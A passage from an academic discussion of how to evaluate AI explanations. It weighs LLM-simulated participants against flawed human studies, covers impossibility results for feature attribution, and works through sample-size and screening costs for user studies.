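A defender of simulation could answer that these are faults of current models. If a future language model reproduced the results of every published study of explanations, its makers might say that it accurately simulates what people notice, misunderstand and trust.

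Hullman and colleagues reply that a language model's success at simulating past studies does not guarantee success on new ones. The model may have learned the published results from its training data, and developers of the largest models usually don't disclose that data. Of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, only one tested the models on new scenarios and compared their predictions with people's. Researchers would also have to show that the model's errors don't vary with whatever they are comparing, such as the kind of explanation. Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who could be sure of this would no longer need the simulation.

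This standard may be too strict for everyday choices. Scientists often trust an instrument because it has worked before, without a guarantee for each new use. If a simulator had correctly predicted the results of many human studies before anyone ran them, it would be reasonable to rely on it for explanations similar to those studied. The evidence that the explanations help people would still depend partly on those human studies. New kinds of explanation would also be the hardest to judge from the simulator's record.

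Researchers can build such a record by listing every combination of explanation and task they care about, testing a random sample on people, and using the results to estimate how accurately the simulator predicts the rest. Hullman and colleagues point out that this works even if the simulator has memorised some of the cases, because the sample represents the whole list. But the estimate applies only to that list, not to explanations invented later.

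Another approach combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In its simplest form, the estimate of people's average score is

human average + λ × (simulated average over all cases − simulated average over the cases people did)

The bracketed term corrects for any chance difference between the cases people completed and the full set. Researchers choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a simulator that predicts people badly gets a weight near zero. With large enough samples, the method gives valid results even if the simulator is biased.

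So far, adding simulated responses to human ones has only slightly reduced the number of participants needed. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Applying the method to two large surveys gave gains of up to 14%. Better simulators could increase these gains, but people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any simulator can predict their answers.

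### The weaknesses of human studies

Human studies also have serious faults. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 studies of explanations published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

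Peters and Carman judged that 68.2% of the papers nevertheless drew conclusions that went beyond the population they had studied, and found no clear evidence that the quantitative papers with broader claims had larger samples. Of the 152 studies of lay users, 70.4% showed no sign of checking whether participants had a technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations.

Their test for a broad conclusion is strict. A single sentence such as "users prefer diverse explanations" counted as one, even if the paper stated its limits elsewhere, whereas the past tense "users preferred" could pass. The 68.2% may therefore include papers that were careful apart from one sentence. The missing power analyses are a more serious problem, because readers cannot tell whether a study that found no benefit had much chance of finding one.

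Results can also depend on the interface. In the pilot for the furniture task, a fuller definition of the importance scores led many participants to adopt a wrong rule. A study using that definition would have tested the wording as well as the explanation. Kenny and colleagues add that human evaluations are hard to reproduce, which makes it difficult to tell whether an effect depends on one display or one group of people.

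A human study with these faults may fail to show that an explanation benefits people, but that doesn't make an objective measure, such as an agent's score, evidence of what people would do. The dependence on wording even supports the second premise, because the same numbers had different effects when people understood them differently.

The objection weakens some of the evidence for the third premise. If a measure ranks explanation A above B and a study with ten people per group finds the reverse, the study may be wrong. Pruthi and colleagues' comparison of student models with crowdworkers and Nguyen and colleagues' test of localisation scores both have this problem. Showing that human factors change a ranking would require a large study, preferably repeated with another group of people and another interface.

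### What a null result means

Objective measures can also help show why an explanation didn't improve people's performance in a study. The study may have been too small, people may have used the explanation badly, or the explanation may have contained nothing useful. A larger study can address the first possibility, but it can't distinguish between the other two. The table shows how an agent's result can help tell them apart.

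| | People improve | People don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent improves** | The explanation probably helps through the information it contains | People don't use the information, or the study is too small to show that they do |
| **Agent doesn't improve** | People add their own knowledge, something other than the information helps them, or the agent has learned badly | The explanation probably adds little for this task |

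The fraud results belong in the lower right, so a clearer display of the same explanations would probably not have helped the analysts much. The sentiment task is similar, since Guo and colleagues found that most of its explanations could add almost nothing. A researcher who had only the human results might have spent months redesigning explanations for a task with little room for improvement.

A mathematical proof can rule out more than a test with an agent can, because it applies to every possible reader. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if adding two models together adds their attributions. The researchers prove that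 such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are. The result covers tasks such as identifying spurious features and advising people how to get a different decision.

In the furniture task, for example, two tables with about the same SHAP value for length could need opposite answers, and no training could teach a person to tell them apart from that value alone. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, once the question is clear, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. Here, someone could increase the length and see how the predicted price changes.

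The theorem proves only that these methods can fail, and SHAP did reveal the missing-ages error. We need an argument or a test for a particular task to show that an explanation lacks the information for it.

A negative result from an agent is less certain than a proof, because a badly designed agent can miss information that a better one would find. Researchers should try several designs before concluding that the information is missing. A calculation showing that a task leaves little room for improvement is more reliable, but it applies to an ideal reasoner, and people may perform worse or know things that are not in the data.

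### The cost of screening

Because an objective measure can identify weak candidates, researchers can use it to decide which explanations to test on people. The saving depends on how many participants each group needs. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the approximate number per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of participants' accuracy and δ is the gain the study should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a gain of 10 points,

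n = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 100 ≈ 35.3

so each group needs about 36 people. Testing ten explanations and a control would take 11 × 36 = 396 people. If screening reduced the ten candidates to two, the study would need 3 × 36 = 108.

The standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. In Chen and colleagues' study of the missing-ages error, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 12 points among people who saw only predictions, 16 with a GAM and 27 with SHAP. Detecting a 10-point difference between the SHAP and prediction-only groups would take about 69 people in each. Some of this variation comes from using short tests. Even if everyone had the same 60% chance of answering each question correctly, scores on a 15-question test would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Asking more questions could reduce the number of participants needed, as long as people don't get tired.

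The calculation also has to allow for multiple comparisons, since a study that compares ten explanations with a control has ten chances of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each group needs about 60 people, or 660 in total. With two comparisons, each group needs about 43, or 129 in total. The eight rejected candidates don't count as comparisons, as long as the screening did not use the participants' answers.

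Whether this saving matters depends on who the participants are. Chen and colleagues paid online workers $2.50 each. At that rate, 660 people would cost $1,650 and 129 would cost about $320, a saving of about $1,330. Building a good agent could easily take more than that in researcher time. Screening is worth much more when the participants are specialists. Chen and Talwalkar report that the fraud analysts had to take time away from their usual work.

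Screening's main risk is discarding an explanation that only people can use. Suppose one of the ten candidates would help people by 10 points, and screening has a 70% chance of including it in the final two. If it is included, the study has an 80% chance of detecting its benefit, so the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Testing all ten on 660 people would have an 80% chance of success. But if only 129 people are available, dividing them among all ten candidates and a control would leave about 12 per group and roughly a 10% chance of success. Screening is therefore a good choice when participants are scarce, but when there are enough to test every candidate, it could needlessly lose the best explanation.

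Researchers can reduce this risk by also testing one low-scoring explanation that people might find useful for a particular reason, such as drawing a doctor's attention to something the agent has no information about. Adding this fourth group would raise the total from 129 people to about 192, including the stricter correction. It would also test the screening, because a low-scoring explanation that clearly helped people would show that the agent had missed something.
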